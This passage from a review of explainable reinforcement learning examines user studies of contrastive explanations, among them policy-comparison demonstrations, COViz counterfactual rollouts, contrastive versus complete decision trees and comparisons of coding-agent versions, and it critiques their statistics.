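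A choice was correct *locally* if the chosen version scored higher on the feedback board, and correct *in general* if that version had the higher average over 18 different boards. Solomon and colleagues compared the groups with Mann–Whitney tests, which check whether results in one group tend to be higher than in another.

### Better on this board or better everywhere

Salient contrasts led to correct choices most often in general. The salient-contrast group did better than the same-context group (p = 0.003) and the random-context and control groups (both p < 0.0001). For local choices, the same-context group did best. It did significantly better than the salient-contrast group (p = 0.04) and the random-context group (p < 0.0001), but its advantage over the control group was not significant (p = 0.088). In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the feedback board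 and 65% improved its average, so accepting every update was a fairly good strategy, especially for local choices.

The groups differed most when an update had made the agent worse:

| Type of choice | Same context | Salient contrast | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful update, judged on the feedback board | 89.8% correct | 77.7% correct | 0.004 |
| Harmful update, judged over all 18 boards | 42.0% correct | 72.7% correct | 0.0002 |

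People who saw the same board accepted most of the harmful updates. This is not surprising, because the program chose the new policy to agree with corrections that people had made on that board. The new policy was therefore likely to look good there even if it was worse elsewhere.

The p-values for these choices are probably too small. With 73 people in one group and 62 in the other, the Mann–Whitney statistic can't exceed 73 × 62 = 4,526, but the reported value for the main comparison is 24,771. The researchers must have counted each choice as a separate observation, although up to five came from the same person and so were not independent. The 31-point gap on harmful updates would probably still be significant under a stricter test, but a result like p = 0.04 might not be.

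The final agents in the salient-contrast group scored 9.77 on average over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 in the random-context group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 in the control group (p < 0.0001). Solomon and colleagues report no significant advantage for the salient-contrast group over the same-context group.

At the end, participants decided whether they or the agent should play a round for a bonus. The salient-contrast group chose the agent most often, but the difference was significant only against the random-context group (p = 0.02; p = 0.068 against the same-context group and p = 0.078 against the control group). It was also the only group in which people who chose the agent had significantly better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006). This result is more encouraging than the higher rate of delegation, because delegating more often helps only if the agent is good enough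 to rely on.

Satisfaction ratings again did not reflect which method was more effective. They averaged 4.98 for the same context, 4.90 for salient contrasts and 4.61 for random contexts, with no significant differences. Participants rated the same context higher than salient contrasts for helping them see how their feedback changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55, p = 0.042). They may well have been right, since the feedback board is the best place to see whether the agent has followed a correction, but it doesn't show whether the new policy is better overall. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing both kinds of demonstration.

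### Finding the right board

The salient-contrast method relies on information that might not be available in practice. Finding the board where the scores differ most requires the value the user places on every outcome. The program had these values in the experiment because the researchers had set the points. But a program with that information could also compute which version was better and report it to the user. Feedback is most useful when the user's preferences are unknown, and the program would then have to estimate them before choosing a board. DISAGREEMENTS avoids this requirement by using the agents' own Q-values, though those may be wrong too.

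The board with the largest difference can also mislead the user. Suppose an update raises the score by 1 on 17 of 18 boards and lowers it by 10 on the other. The new version is better by about 0.4 on average, but the user sees only the board where it scores 10 lower and will probably reject it. Rejecting it might be sensible if the loss were a serious accident, but not if the aim is to choose the policy with the higher average. Showing the average difference next to the demonstration would help.

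Despite these limits, both papers show that a contrast can be global. Their demonstrations help people judge one whole policy against another, while many contrastive explanations answer a question about one action. Unlike van der Waa and colleagues' method, they don't require the user to describe a foil. The user also doesn't have to remember what the other policy does, because the demonstration shows both. This works only when the user's question is about two policies that already exist. Comparing the robot with an earlier version that also avoided the short route can't explain why it avoids that route.

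### Two versions of a language-model agent

People who use agents built on language models face a similar choice whenever a new model comes out. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compares successive models on 110 programming tasks. GPT-5.4 took an average of 24.4 actions per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8. Claude Opus 4.6 used a command for reading selected lines in 6.9% of its file reads, and Opus 5 used it in 57.7%. The paper also compares 60 pairs of agents whose success rates were within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked, whereas two sets of runs by the same agent did so only 6.4% of the time. Like the Frogger agents, these agents can behave differently even when their results are similar. However, these averages don't show a user where a new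 version would act differently or whether the change would be an improvement.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) used a procedure closer to DISAGREEMENTS, stopping a coding agent partway through a task, copying its situation and letting a different model continue. When the switch came early, the new model's first action differed from the original in about three-quarters of cases. But when the same model continued from the copy, its first action also differed in 35% of cases for the smaller model and 6% for the larger one. A summary of disagreements between two versions of a language-model agent would therefore need a control like this to separate real changes from chance. The two models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about how such differences affect success.

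*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an approach that takes fewer resources, which is to give the new model the tool results recorded during the old model's run and compare their conclusions step by step. This can work as long as both models would have used the same tools in the same way. But after Gonuguntla's early switches, only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps still matched what happened.

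*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) showed users comparisons of this kind. Sixteen people supplied a recording of their work with a coding agent, and the researchers replayed part of it with three other agents and a simulated version of the user. After reading the replays side by side without knowing which agent was which, 14 people changed their ranking of the agents and 10 changed their first choice. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model would have been good enough for their session. The study had no independent measure of which agent was best for each person, so the new rankings may not have been more accurate. The replays also came from the users' own sessions, which makes them similar to Solomon and colleagues' same-context demonstrations. People liked those demonstrations, but they often failed to reveal a harmful update.

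## Showing what would have followed the agent's second choice

COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization) gives users a comparison when they have only one agent's policy to watch. It makes the agent take an action it would not have chosen and records what happens next. Amitai and colleagues published the system at the AAAI conference in 2024. They adapted it from DISAGREEMENTS, but in COViz both branches belong to the same agent.

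### One forced action, then the agent's own policy

The agent acts in a simulation as usual, and at every state the program does the following:

1. It saves the state and looks up the agent's second-best action.
2. It forces the agent to take that action, then lets the agent follow its own policy until the branch is k steps long.
3. It restores the saved state, and the agent takes the action it preferred.

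Amitai and colleagues tested COViz on a simulated highway, with k set to 7 and 200 simulations of each agent. An 80-step run needs up to 560 extra simulation steps, but the program can run these in advance. The two paths may not have time to separate with a smaller k, while a larger k gives later decisions more influence on where the car ends up, so the clip shows less about the action in question.

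In the video, the agent's car is green, and a red rectangle starts around it and moves away to show where the car would have gone had the agent taken its second choice. The viewer sees the difference in outcome but still has to work out why the agent preferred one path to the other. Each path is also a single rollout, so a clip of the robot at the junction would usually make the short route look better.

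### Four pairs that stand for the whole policy

A user can ask for the pair of paths at any state the agent visited. COViz can also collect the most consequential pairs into a global summary. In the studies, a summary had four clips, and no two clips could share more than five states. COViz ranked the pairs by last-state importance, which here is the difference between the agent's values for the final states of the two paths. Because only one agent is involved, its values need no rescaling, and two agents' preferences can't cancel out as they can in DISAGREEMENTS.

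Amitai and colleagues interpret this score as the estimated loss from taking the alternative, but it leaves out the rewards along the way, as in DISAGREEMENTS. After 7 steps on the long route, the robot is one step from the goal, and its position has an estimated value of 9.5. On the short route, the trip ended after 4 steps, so no rewards remain and the value is 0. The pair therefore scores 9.5, although the two routes are worth 6 and 4, a difference of only 2. This matters less on a highway, where there is no finish line. A path that ends in a crash has no future rewards, so it will usually score high, as it should.

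### Whether the second choice is the right foil

*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) described an earlier version of the method, called "contrastive highlights", which always used the second-best action as the foil. In COViz the foil is configurable and could also be the worst action or one the user selects, but the studies used only the second-best action. Amitai and colleagues assume that this is the most relevant foil because it is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. They leave user-selected actions to future work.

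But the agent's second choice may not be what the user expected. Suppose a car brakes behind a lorry, and its second choice was to move to the left lane. A passenger who thought the lorry was far away may wonder why the car didn't keep its speed. COViz would compare braking with changing lanes and show two safe manoeuvres. It would not show the crash that keeping the same speed would have caused, because that option was the car's third choice or worse.

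Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied which foil people think a questioner has in mind. Their 200 participants read 15 short stories, each with three possible foils. One group chose the foil behind a why-question. The other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what had happened, or what could have happened instead. In one story, Frank wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would work better than opening a window. Before readers know the outcome, Frank seems likely to act. Once they learn that Sally opened the window, the most natural foil is Sally turning on the air conditioning.

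Across the stories, the choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (r = 0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58). The strongest correlation is not very surprising, because asking what could have happened instead is almost the same as asking for the foil. Still, it suggests that people find the foil by thinking about the situation after the event, which they can do without knowing how the agent ranked its options. The agent's second-best action will match their foil only when they and the agent judge the options in much the same way. The stories were about people, so the results may not carry over exactly to robots or cars.

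When only two actions are possible, the foil is obvious. The highway agent has five, so there are four possible foils at every step. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) describes asking the user as the simplest way to choose among several foils, and predicting what the user expected as another. A language model could attempt the prediction, but Besch and Gerstenberg's results raise doubts about its reliability. Llama-3.1-70B picked the most common human answer in 12 of the 15 stories and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two smaller models picked it in 6 and 5, while guessing would give 5. Newer models may do better, but asking is still safer when the user is there to answer.

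The assumption can also fail when the second-best action has nearly the same effect as the best. If a car is already at top speed, accelerating and doing nothing have the same effect, so the red rectangle would never leave the green car. The ranking keeps such pairs out of a summary because their final states have the same value. But it doesn't help a user who has asked about that moment. The program would then need to skip to the best action that leads somewhere different.

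For some purposes, though, the second-best action is a good default. The agent's choice between two attractive options shows what it values more, while a comparison with the worst action may show only that it avoids crashes. Amitai and colleagues tested their method on a task of this kind.

### Three drivers with different preferences

They trained three agents to drive on the highway with different rewards:

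| Agent | Changing lanes | High speed | Rightmost lane | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 | −3 |

Participants watched four scenarios for each agent and judged which of two rewards, such as high speed or changing lanes, the agent preferred. They could go back to the explanations while answering and earned a 30-cent bonus for each agent whose preferences they identified correctly.

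The first study recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 115 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished unusually fast. Each person saw one kind of explanation for all three agents. Some saw COViz videos, some saw reward bars (the agent's Q-value split by type of reward), and some saw both. A control group saw a summary of the agent's behaviour with neither. In the second study, 49 people each saw COViz, reward bars and both together, with a different agent for each.

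| Explanation | People in first study | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 27 | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 30 | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 31 | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 27 | 64% | 63% |

The combination of COViz and reward bars did significantly better than either alone in both studies (p < 0.001 for all four comparisons, Mann–Whitney tests). COViz and reward bars did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.22 in the first study and 0.064 in the second), but COViz scored lower both times.

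Amitai and colleagues also report a significant improvement over the control group (U = 607, p = 0.002), but they don't make clear which explanation produced it. With 27 people each in the combination and control groups, a U of 607 would give a p-value far below 0.002. The figures better fit a comparison between the control group and one of the single explanations, so COViz alone may have helped a little.

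It is harder to say whether 42% is a good score. In the earlier version of the studies, participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent between the two rewards. If the later studies kept that option, random guessing would be right a third of the time, which fits the claim that each explanation alone beat chance. But no agent had equal rewards for any two behaviours, so someone who never chose "indifferent" and otherwise guessed would get 50%. Only participants given both explanations together scored higher than that.

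The two kinds of explanation seem to complement each other. A video shows the car leaving the right-hand lane but not how negatively the agent values that, while the bars give the agent's valuation without showing what the car would do. One participant wrote that the two helped together, "but separately I was a lot more confused".

The second set of reward bars may also explain the gain. As the paper describes the materials, the group given only reward bars saw them for the agent's chosen action, while the combined group saw a video and bars for both the chosen action and the alternative. Comparing the two sets of bars may have been enough to reveal the agent's preferences. Testing a group with both sets of bars and no video would have shown how much the video contributed.

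In the second study, the combination always came last, so participants had already practised the task, as Amitai and colleagues acknowledge. The study also used a statistical test meant for separate groups, although the same people saw every explanation. Neither problem affects the first study, which found much the same scores.

The combination helped most with agent 1 in the first study. Amitai and colleagues call this agent tricky because its strongest preference is for changing lanes, its second is for the rightmost lane, and the two behaviours are correlated. The table of rewards lists those preferences under agent 3, so the paper's agent labels may be mixed up.

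Participants did not prefer the explanation that helped them most. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last. Some found the combination confusing. In the first study, the control group had the lowest score but gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7. The differences in satisfaction were not significant. Amitai and colleagues suggest revealing the material gradually and letting users decide how much to view at once.

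### When the agent can undo the change

These results depend partly on which states people saw. Amitai and colleagues first considered selecting states by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. In those states, the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that it did so as soon as it regained control, so the two paths were almost identical. Last-state importance avoids this by favouring pairs of paths that still differ after seven steps.

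They also repeated the main study with states sampled at random from the agents' runs, which are more typical of everyday driving. When the sampled states were informative, all three explanations were useful and did not differ significantly. When the states were less informative, COViz alone and reward bars alone did worse than chance, while the combination still did better than chance. COViz therefore seems to need carefully selected moments, and a user who asks about an ordinary one may learn little from the video.

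Amitai and colleagues attribute this weakness to COViz changing only one action. The problem is worse when actions are brief or continuous. If a car chooses its acceleration ten times a second, forcing it to brake at 3 metres per second squared for one step slows it by only 0.3 metres per second. Even if the car never made up the lost speed, seven steps later it would be only about 20 centimetres behind where it would otherwise have been. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead, which requires a way to choose the sequence.

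Some systems search for an alternative sequence of actions. Saulières lists three works that do so with an evolutionary algorithm or dynamic programming. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) looked for ways an agent driving on a highway could have avoided a crash. Their algorithm repeatedly varies and recombines the last five actions before the crash and keeps the best results. It favours sequences that change few actions, change them late, and still avoid the crash when the other cars behave differently.

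ACTER found a way to avoid 89% of 247 crashes. Methods that changed a single action, at a moment picked by a measure such as the Q-value gap, avoided between 15% and 53%. ACTER's sequences changed an average of only 1.5 of their five actions, so roughly half of them or more must have changed just one. Much of its advantage therefore probably came from searching more thoroughly for the right moment and action. These results don't show how well COViz would do, because COViz lets the agent react after the forced action, while these methods keep to a fixed sequence.

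In ACTER's user study, showing people better alternative actions did not improve their understanding. Sixty people saw explanations of crashes. Half saw which past actions to change and what to do instead, while the other half saw only which actions to change. Both groups had success rates between 42% and 43%.

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, object that COViz selects its alternatives by a rule of thumb and works only with discrete actions. They train a new policy to find sequences that earn more reward than the original while changing it as little as possible. It maximises

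G(τ′) − λ · D(τ, τ′)

where τ is the original run and τ′ the alternative, G is the total reward, D measures how far the actions have changed in proportion to their original size, and λ sets how much those changes count. In an example about insulin doses for a diabetes patient, slightly different doses over an hour raise the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7. The user can also require certain doses in certain states, for example to respect a doctor's prescription.

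In a spacecraft-landing task, the method found a better alternative for 81% of test runs. Rerunning the original policy with the same number of attempts found one for 61%, so many of the method's improvements may be partly due to luck. Dong and colleagues did not test the explanations on people. Unlike COViz, their method shows how the agent could have done better, so it cannot explain to users why an action they proposed was worse than the agent's.

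### Starting from the action the user expected

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) let the user supply the alternative but otherwise produce the two paths much as COViz does. Their program compares the paths using *influence predictors*, extra models that learn during training how strongly each source of reward affects each state. It then outputs a one-sentence explanation, for example that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, while going up "feels safer".

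In one test, 81 people predicted whether an agent in a grid would go up or down. The researchers arranged for everyone's first prediction to be wrong, so the explanation contrasted the agent's path with the one the participant had expected. On the next two predictions, 86% of people who saw these explanations were right both times, compared with 67% of those who saw average Q-values, 63% of those who saw a heat map of the agent's values and 55% of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between 86% and 55% was statistically significant. Since the agent could go only up or down, a rule that always picked the second-best action would have produced the same alternative. The study therefore supports explaining a path in words, but doesn't show whether users benefit from choosing the alternative themselves.

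Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, also start from the action the user wanted, but they train a model to work backwards and generate an image of the situation in which the agent would have taken that action. They don't show what would have followed it. In their study, an agent failed to make coffee because the researchers had moved, removed or blocked something in its surroundings. Seventy people watched videos of four such failures and chose the cause from lists of objects and events.

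Participants who also saw the generated images were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the videos and snapshots. Guessing would have been right one time in sixteen. The gain was large in all four scenarios, but the researchers had deliberately made the agents brittle. Each had trained in surroundings that never changed, so the image of what it expected was probably close to a picture of the original layout, and participants could look for differences. The researchers also chose the desired action, which was always the one that would have led to coffee. Unlike a rollout of the agent's second choice, the images show a user what to put back, but the study did not compare the two methods.

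## A direct test of contrastive against complete explanations

People who work alongside an agent often just need to know what it will do next. Narayanan and colleagues tested whether contrastive or complete explanations serve this purpose better, in an experiment presented at a 2022 NeurIPS workshop. They measured how quickly and accurately people could use the explanations, whereas Van der Waa and colleagues had asked people which explanations they preferred.

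### Two trees for the same policy

Both kinds of explanation were decision trees. A complete tree always gives the agent's action, π(s). What a contrastive tree gives, e(s), also depends on a policy π_c that the user already knows:

e(s) = π(s) if π(s) ≠ π_c(s), and "same as contrast" otherwise

In the experiment, the agent was Bob and the known policy belonged to Alice, a player in a maze game. Alice moved up if her vertical position was below 10 and down otherwise, but stayed put if an obstacle was in her way. Some branches of a contrastive tree ended in an action, such as "right", and others ended in "same as Alice".

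Suppose Bob moves right in the five leftmost columns and does the same as Alice everywhere else. The contrastive tree needs only two endings, or *leaves*, "right" and "same as Alice". The complete tree needs five, because it must specify when Bob moves up, when he moves down and when an obstacle stops him.

The smaller tree doesn't necessarily take less work to read. Readers of either tree make three checks to find Bob's move in column 12 and row 14. A reader of the complete tree checks the column, the row and whether there is an obstacle below. A reader of the contrastive tree checks the column, sees "same as Alice", and then has to check the row and the obstacle from memory.

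A contrastive tree can also be larger than the complete tree. If Bob always chooses "up", the complete tree is a single leaf. The contrastive tree needs three leaves, because Bob matches Alice only where her position is below 10 and nothing blocks her. Although Bob and Alice agree in nearly half the maze, the contrast makes the description longer. Whether contrast shortens a description depends on how easily someone can describe where the two policies differ, as well as how often they differ.

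### Predicting Bob's moves

The maze was a 20 by 20 grid with some squares blocked. Narayanan and colleagues generated policies at random from simple rules about Bob's position, then trained a complete tree and a contrastive tree for each policy. They kept only policies for which both trees were at least 99% accurate, so errors in the trees could hardly affect the results.

Small trees had 4 or 5 leaves and a depth of 3, and large trees had 9 or 10 leaves and a depth of 5. Each of the two trees could be small or large, giving four size combinations. The researchers chose two policies for each combination, eight in total.

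Each participant answered four questions with complete trees and four with contrastive trees, one for each combination of sizes, and never saw the same policy twice. Each question showed Bob's position on the map with the tree beside it. Participants chose his next move from five options (up, down, left, right or stay put), then rated how hard the question was from 1 to 5.

Before the contrastive questions, participants memorised Alice's rule and had to answer five practice questions about it correctly. In each combination, the contrastive tree led to "same as Alice" for one of the two policies and directly to an action for the other.

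Because the instructions put accuracy before speed, the researchers expected most answers to be right and used response time as their main measure. They subtracted each person's average time so that generally slow readers would not distort the comparison.

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 36 who failed a set of practice questions twice. All but one of the remaining 51 still remembered Alice's rule halfway through the contrastive questions. The results therefore apply to people who can read decision trees fairly comfortably. The researchers point out that real users in high-risk settings would probably get more training than the participants did.

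### Faster and easier without Alice

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Difficulty rating | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier (p = 0.002) | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.004) | Complete easier (p = 0.011) | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete faster (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) | 90% | 80% |
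| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) | 84% | 92% |

Participants answered faster with complete trees in both conditions where the contrastive tree was large. They rated complete trees as easier in both conditions where the complete tree was small. Contrastive trees did not do significantly better on any measure, even when they were about half the size of the complete trees.

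For the condition with two large trees, the paper gives the p-value for response time as 0.0074 in the main text and 0.000074 in the appendix. The t statistic of −4.33 shows that the appendix is right, because with about 50 people a p-value of 0.0074 would correspond to a t of about −2.8. The smaller value also fits the paper's correction for running 16 tests, which ranks the tests by p-value and puts this one third. The difference is significant with either value.

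The researchers also dropped a few pairs of answers in which one answer took more than two minutes. Judging by the accuracy figures, five of these pairs came from the condition with a small complete tree and a large contrastive one. The rule may therefore have removed some of the slowest answers with contrastive trees, though Narayanan and colleagues report that keeping the dropped pairs does not change the statistical results.

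Accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition, but the tests had little chance of finding a difference. They depend only on people who got exactly one of the two questions right, and each condition had only 8 to 11 of them. With two large trees, for example, 8 people were right only with the complete tree and 3 only with the contrastive one. Across all four conditions, the count was 24 to 15 in favour of complete trees, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

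In both conditions where people answered significantly faster with complete trees, they were also right more often, so they don't seem to have been faster through carelessness.

At the end, participants compared contrastive and complete explanations. The appendix reports only a test statistic of 18.84, which for 51 people corresponds to a 41 to 10 split. The 41 almost certainly preferred complete trees, since the researchers conclude that people generally did.

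### Whether recalling Alice was the problem

The contrastive trees added a step by design, because a reader who reached "same as Alice" had to work out what Alice would do before answering. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have slowed people down, but they don't claim to have shown this.

Earlier experiments support the idea indirectly. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people use written rules to choose meals and medicines for imaginary aliens. Some rules spelled out a condition in full, while others named it and defined the name on a separate line. People took about 13 seconds longer to answer with named conditions in the medical version and 8 seconds longer in the food version. Each additional concept added about 6 seconds, and each additional line added only about 1.

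"Same as Alice" also names a rule that the reader has to find elsewhere. In the alien experiments, names slowed people down even though the definitions were on the screen and didn't have to be remembered, so printing Alice's rule beside the tree might help less than one would hope. Marking her move on the map would remove the extra step of looking up the rule.

But one result in the maze study's appendix counts against recall as the whole explanation. It comes from a test labelled "contrast reference impact", which the paper doesn't describe. The figures fit a comparison of response times across all 197 contrastive answers, between questions that ended in "same as Alice" and questions that ended in an action. If recalling Alice's rule took the time, people should have been slower on the questions that required it. If the test made this comparison, it found no significant difference (p = 0.60).

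This result is compatible with recall taking extra time. Participants may have rehearsed Alice's rule throughout the contrastive questions, in case they needed it, which would have slowed them on both kinds of question. The test could also have missed a moderate difference.

The contrastive trees may also have been harder because their branches have to follow the boundaries of two policies at once, which may have made the tests in them seem less natural. Practice could have affected the results too, since participants answered the two types of question in separate blocks and the paper doesn't report whether the order varied.

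### What the experiment can't settle

Narayanan and colleagues conclude that complete explanations are "often preferred and never worse", at least when they are reasonably small. "Often preferred" is well supported for trees like theirs, but "never worse" is too strong because it rests on differences that were not statistically significant.

The result is unclear where contrast should help most, when the complete tree is large and the contrastive one is small. The t statistic implies that contrastive trees were faster by 0.06 standard deviations of the within-person difference in time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 in favor of contrastive trees to about 0.23 in favor of complete trees. The experiment therefore can't rule out that contrastive trees have an advantage here of 0.28, the amount by which complete trees were faster when both trees were small. Accuracy in this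 condition was also higher with contrastive trees, at 92% compared with 84%, but neither the time difference nor the accuracy difference was significant.

The trees were also small by the standards of real policies. The largest had only 10 leaves, because the researchers wanted the trees to fit on the screen and not be too difficult. The researchers expect contrastive explanations to do better against much larger complete trees. This seems likely, since the complete tree's apparent lead over a small contrastive tree disappeared when the complete tree roughly doubled in size.

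A contrastive tree would have to stay small to help. Larger contrastive trees seem to have slowed people considerably (p = 0.000004), while the effect of size for complete trees was not significant after correction (p = 0.048). If a complicated policy differs from the familiar one in complicated ways, both trees will be large, which is the condition where contrastive trees did worst on response time.

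The results also depend on only eight policies, with one position in the maze for each. A larger sample of people would not show whether the same pattern holds for other policies.

Participants could see the tree while they answered, so the experiment measured how fast they could look up an action, not how much of the policy they had learned. Someone who has to act without the tree might do better remembering three differences than ten leaves. The researchers originally asked some participants to describe Bob's strategy in a sentence or two, which would have come closer to testing this. They dropped the question because even people who did well on the main task found it unclear.

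*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends measuring response time alongside tasks such as action prediction, as a rough indicator of mental effort, which is how Narayanan and colleagues used it. A few seconds might matter a lot to someone reacting to a moving robot, but not to someone deciding whether to buy one.

A more basic limit is that the experiment tested only explanations of actions. Bob's policies were random, so he had no goal or reason for what he did. If Alice took the short route at the robot's junction and Bob took the long one, both trees would give "long route", and neither would include the trap. The results therefore don't apply to explanations of outcomes or reasons, such as those in Winikoff's 2026 study of full and contrastive answers.

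Alice's rule also wasn't a foil in Miller's sense, an alternative that the questioner had expected. Participants had learned it a few minutes earlier, and nothing suggested that Bob should follow it. The experiment tested contrast as a way to shorten a description, not as an answer to someone's surprise.

### When the user already follows the old policy

The case for contrastive explanations is stronger when two policies overlap heavily and the user knows one of them well. For example, a hospital might change three branches of a 200-branch treatment protocol. A nurse who has followed the old protocol for years would need only the three changes, and a complete description of the new one would make her search 200 branches to find them. She would probably remember the old protocol easily because she uses it every day.

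In *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) developed a method for situations like this. Their example is a fitness app that suggests changes to a user's routine. It might explain that for someone who mostly does cardio, lifting weights afterwards instead of stretching will improve fat loss. The explanation gives the new action, the old action and the difference in outcome, so the user doesn't have to recall what they would have done at the point of change, as a reader who sees "same as Alice" does.

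The program produces such explanations in four steps:

1. It simulates both policies and looks for states where they would probably take different actions and end up in different next states. Whenever it finds one, it follows both policies from there, up to a fixed number of splits.
2. It trains a simple classifier to group these states into regions that a person can recognise, such as "after cardio".
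3. It estimates how the policies differ on outcomes the user has chosen, which need not be part of the agent's reward.
4. It follows the new policy from each starting state, lists the regions where it departs from the old one, and adds the difference in outcomes.

The branching in step 1 resembles that of DISAGREEMENTS, but the result is a written list meant to cover all the important differences, rather than a sample of five clips.

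Step 3 is difficult when nobody has tried the new policy. For example, a fitness app has records of what happened under the user's old routine but can only estimate what would happen under the new one. The program therefore calculates a confidence interval for the new outcome. The explanation describes the new policy as better if the old outcome lies below the whole interval and as worse if it lies above. If the old outcome lies inside the interval, the explanation describes the difference as unknown. This is a useful safeguard, but a user who learns only that an outcome will be "better" doesn't know by how much.

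For the robot, an explanation in this form could be that taking the long route instead of the short one at the junction will make the trip longer but prevent it from ending in the trap. This explanation includes the reason for the choice, which neither of Narayanan and colleagues' trees would include. Because the program estimates average outcomes over many runs, it can detect the one trip in ten that ends in the trap.

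The explanations are sometimes longer than they need to be. In a small example with 11 states, the two policies differ in two important states, but the explanation has seven sentences, most of which cover only one starting state each. Four of the seven are essentially the same except for the starting state, and another two also match each other, so three sentences would have been enough.

### Choosing a policy with few differences to explain

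If the best new policy differs from the old one almost everywhere, even a good summary of the differences will be long. Yao and colleagues therefore also change how the program chooses the new policy. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that don't depart from the old policy too often:

maximise E[Σ R(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ C(s_t, a_t)] ≤ κ

Here R is the reward at each step. C is 1 when the new policy's action differs from the old policy's most likely action, and 0 otherwise, so κ is the limit on the new policy's average number of departures per run. The program also requires a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, because users would find it hard to follow advice that varies at random.

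Suppose that a robot passes three junctions on every trip, and that changing its action would gain 2 at the first, 1.5 at the second and 0.2 at the third. The limit then has these effects:

| κ | Junctions where the action changes | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | First | 2 |
| 2 | First and second | 3.5 |
| 3 | All three | 3.7 |

A user might reasonably settle for two changes, since the third adds little and is one more thing to remember.

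Yao and colleagues tested this on their small example and on a navigation task where an agent crosses a map to reach a goal. There, the best policy required three changes. It collected more reward than the old policy but spent less time in a strip of the map where the user wanted the agent to stay. With κ set to 2, the policy collected less reward than the best one but stayed in the strip longer. An ordinary method that improved the old policy step by step found only the best policy in this task, so the user would not have had a choice.

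The limit applies to the average number of departures per run, but a complete list of differences needs an entry for every place where a departure can happen, so the limit doesn't quite control the length of the explanation. If the robot passes a junction on only one trip in ten, a change there adds just 0.1 to the average. With κ at 1, the new policy could differ at ten such junctions, and someone who wanted to know the whole policy would have to learn ten changes. A limit on the number of regions where the policies differ would match the length of the list better.

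Choosing a policy partly because it is easy to explain also carries a risk. A low κ could exclude a change that matters only occasionally but prevents a serious accident, if other changes bring more reward. The user would get a short, accurate list of changes with no hint that the program had rejected a safer policy. Showing the results for several values of κ would at least show how much each limit reduces the reward.

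Yao and colleagues did not test their explanations on people. They assume that contrastive explanations help people understand machine learning models and that short ones are easier to use. The maze experiment gives some reason to doubt the first assumption, but it did not test explanations like theirs, which name both actions and include outcomes.

### A contrast with what people would have chosen

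Some later evidence favours contrastive explanations when the foil is close to the user's own thinking. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) studied people who chose exercises with advice from an AI system. One model recommended an exercise, and another predicted what an average person would choose. The explanation covered only how the two choices differed.

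The 628 participants were divided among five conditions. One group had no AI advice, and another saw an ordinary explanation that gave the reasons for the recommendation without mentioning an alternative. The other three saw explanations that contrasted the recommendation with the predicted human choice, a random choice, or a choice they had already made.

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice improved their own decision-making significantly more than people who saw the ordinary explanation. Their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. The predicted foil also led to more learning than a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant. It worked about as well as using people's actual choices as the foil, and participants felt more competent and independent with it. So a program may not always have to ask the user for a foil, at least when most people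 make similar mistakes.

This doesn't contradict the maze experiment, because the two studies differed in three ways, any of which could explain why contrast helped in one but not the other. Buçinca and colleagues explained reasons, while the maze trees gave only actions. The foil in Buçinca's study was something participants might well have chosen, while Alice's rule was arbitrary. Buçinca's study also measured what people could do on their own, while people in the maze experiment could always see the tree.

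The exercise study was about single choices and measured learning only over a short period, so it can't show whether people would learn a whole policy better from contrastive explanations. Solomon and colleagues tested contrasts between whole policies in 2025, but their participants judged which of two versions of an agent was better and didn't predict its actions. Neither study compared contrasts with a complete description of a policy. To find out when contrastive explanations are worth the effort, researchers could repeat the maze experiment with much larger trees and a policy that participants already follow, then take the trees away before asking what the agent will do.

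## Contrastive and full answers from goal-based agents

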